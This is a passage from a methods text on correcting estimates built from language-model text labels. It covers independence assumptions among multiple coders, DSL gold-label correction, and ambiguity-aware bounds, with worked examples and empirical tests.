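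This method assumes that the coders' errors are independent, and its estimate can be wrong when they aren't. Suppose three coders each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90, and 200 of 1,000 documents contain an obligation. Among the other 800, 50 are worded in a way that leads all three coders to report an obligation, and the remaining false alarms are independent. Each coder reports 26 percent. Solving for the seven unknowns (the true share and each coder's sensitivity and specificity) gives a share of 24.8 percent instead of the true 20 percent, because the method counts nearly all of the 50 documents as true cases when all three coders agree on them. If such wording becomes more common from one wave to the next, the corrected series will rise even if the true share stays the same.

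Language models do share errors to at least this extent, as the tasks on tweets and threats showed. Egami and Shin therefore weaken the assumption by letting error rates vary with observed features of the text, such as length, language and style. Two coders may then both do badly on long documents, and their errors have to be independent only among documents that are alike in those features. Egami and Shin also advise using models from different families, treating related models as a single coder, and including independent human coders even if they are less accurate.

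Three coders can't test the assumption, because they supply only seven numbers for seven unknowns. Four coders supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, and the six extra numbers can show that the assumption is false. Egami and Shin point out that passing this test doesn't prove the assumption true. If the same wording misleads all four coders, the numbers may fit well even though the estimate is wrong.

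In a simulation with independent errors, the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94.8 percent of the time with three coders. Intervals from a majority vote of the same coders contained it 1.8 percent of the time. The more telling test used labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 on 1,412 online complaints in China, where the errors might not be independent. Egami and Shin estimated how alleging wrongdoing by local officials affected whether a complaint was reported upward.

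| Method | Estimate | Intervals containing the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on all complaints (the benchmark) | −1.04 | – |
| One model's labels, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three models, no gold labels | −0.84 | 86% |
| DSL with 500 gold labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The method was far better than using any one model's labels uncorrected, but its 95% intervals missed the true value about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. Two of the three models came from the same company, which goes against the method's own guidance. On this evidence it is a reasonable fallback for a group that can't get gold labels, but Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a small gold sample when the independence of the errors is in serious doubt. The two approaches can be combined by using the three-coder estimate in place of the machine label in the DSL formula, so that the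 gold labels correct any bias from the shared errors.

### Documents with no single right label

All of these corrections assume that every document has one true label. When some documents don't, Nakamura and colleagues propose giving a share as a range, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. It counts every ambiguous document as a no at the lower end and as a yes at the upper end.

Suppose each wave has 1,000 documents, that 180 in the first and 230 in the second clearly contain an obligation, and that another 50 in each are ambiguous. The share is then between 18 and 23 percent in the first wave and between 23 and 28 percent in the second, so the change could be anything from 0 to 10 points. Gold labels can't narrow that range, however many the group collects, because the labelers would only be choosing one reading.

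The two ends of the range come from coding the ambiguous documents one way in the first wave and the opposite way in the second. Applying any one rule to both waves, such as counting all ambiguous documents as yes, would give a rise of 5 points. The bounds are therefore pessimistic for a one-pass series, where a single coder probably treats ambiguous documents the same way throughout. They are much less pessimistic after a model swap, since the new model may well code those documents differently.

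Reviewing every document for ambiguity would take too long, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models as a rough sign of it. They have people judge a random sample, then correct the rough sign with the same formula that corrects a machine label. They advise counting unclear cases in the sample as ambiguous, because that only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous document makes it too narrow.

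The researchers tried this on 4,525 passages about climate change from United Nations speeches, to test which countries present it as a security issue. Seven open-weight models coded the passages, and the researchers reviewed 200 at random and judged 24 ambiguous. With 12 percent of the passages open to either reading, the sign of an estimated difference between groups of countries could reverse. DSL and the uncorrected regression gave much narrower intervals on the same data because both assume each passage has a definite label.

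If 12 percent of the documents were ambiguous in each of two waves, the bounds on the change would be 24 points apart, too wide to support most claims about a trend. Nakamura and colleagues see the bounds as a last step, after the group has clarified the codebook until further changes settle no more of the disputed cases.
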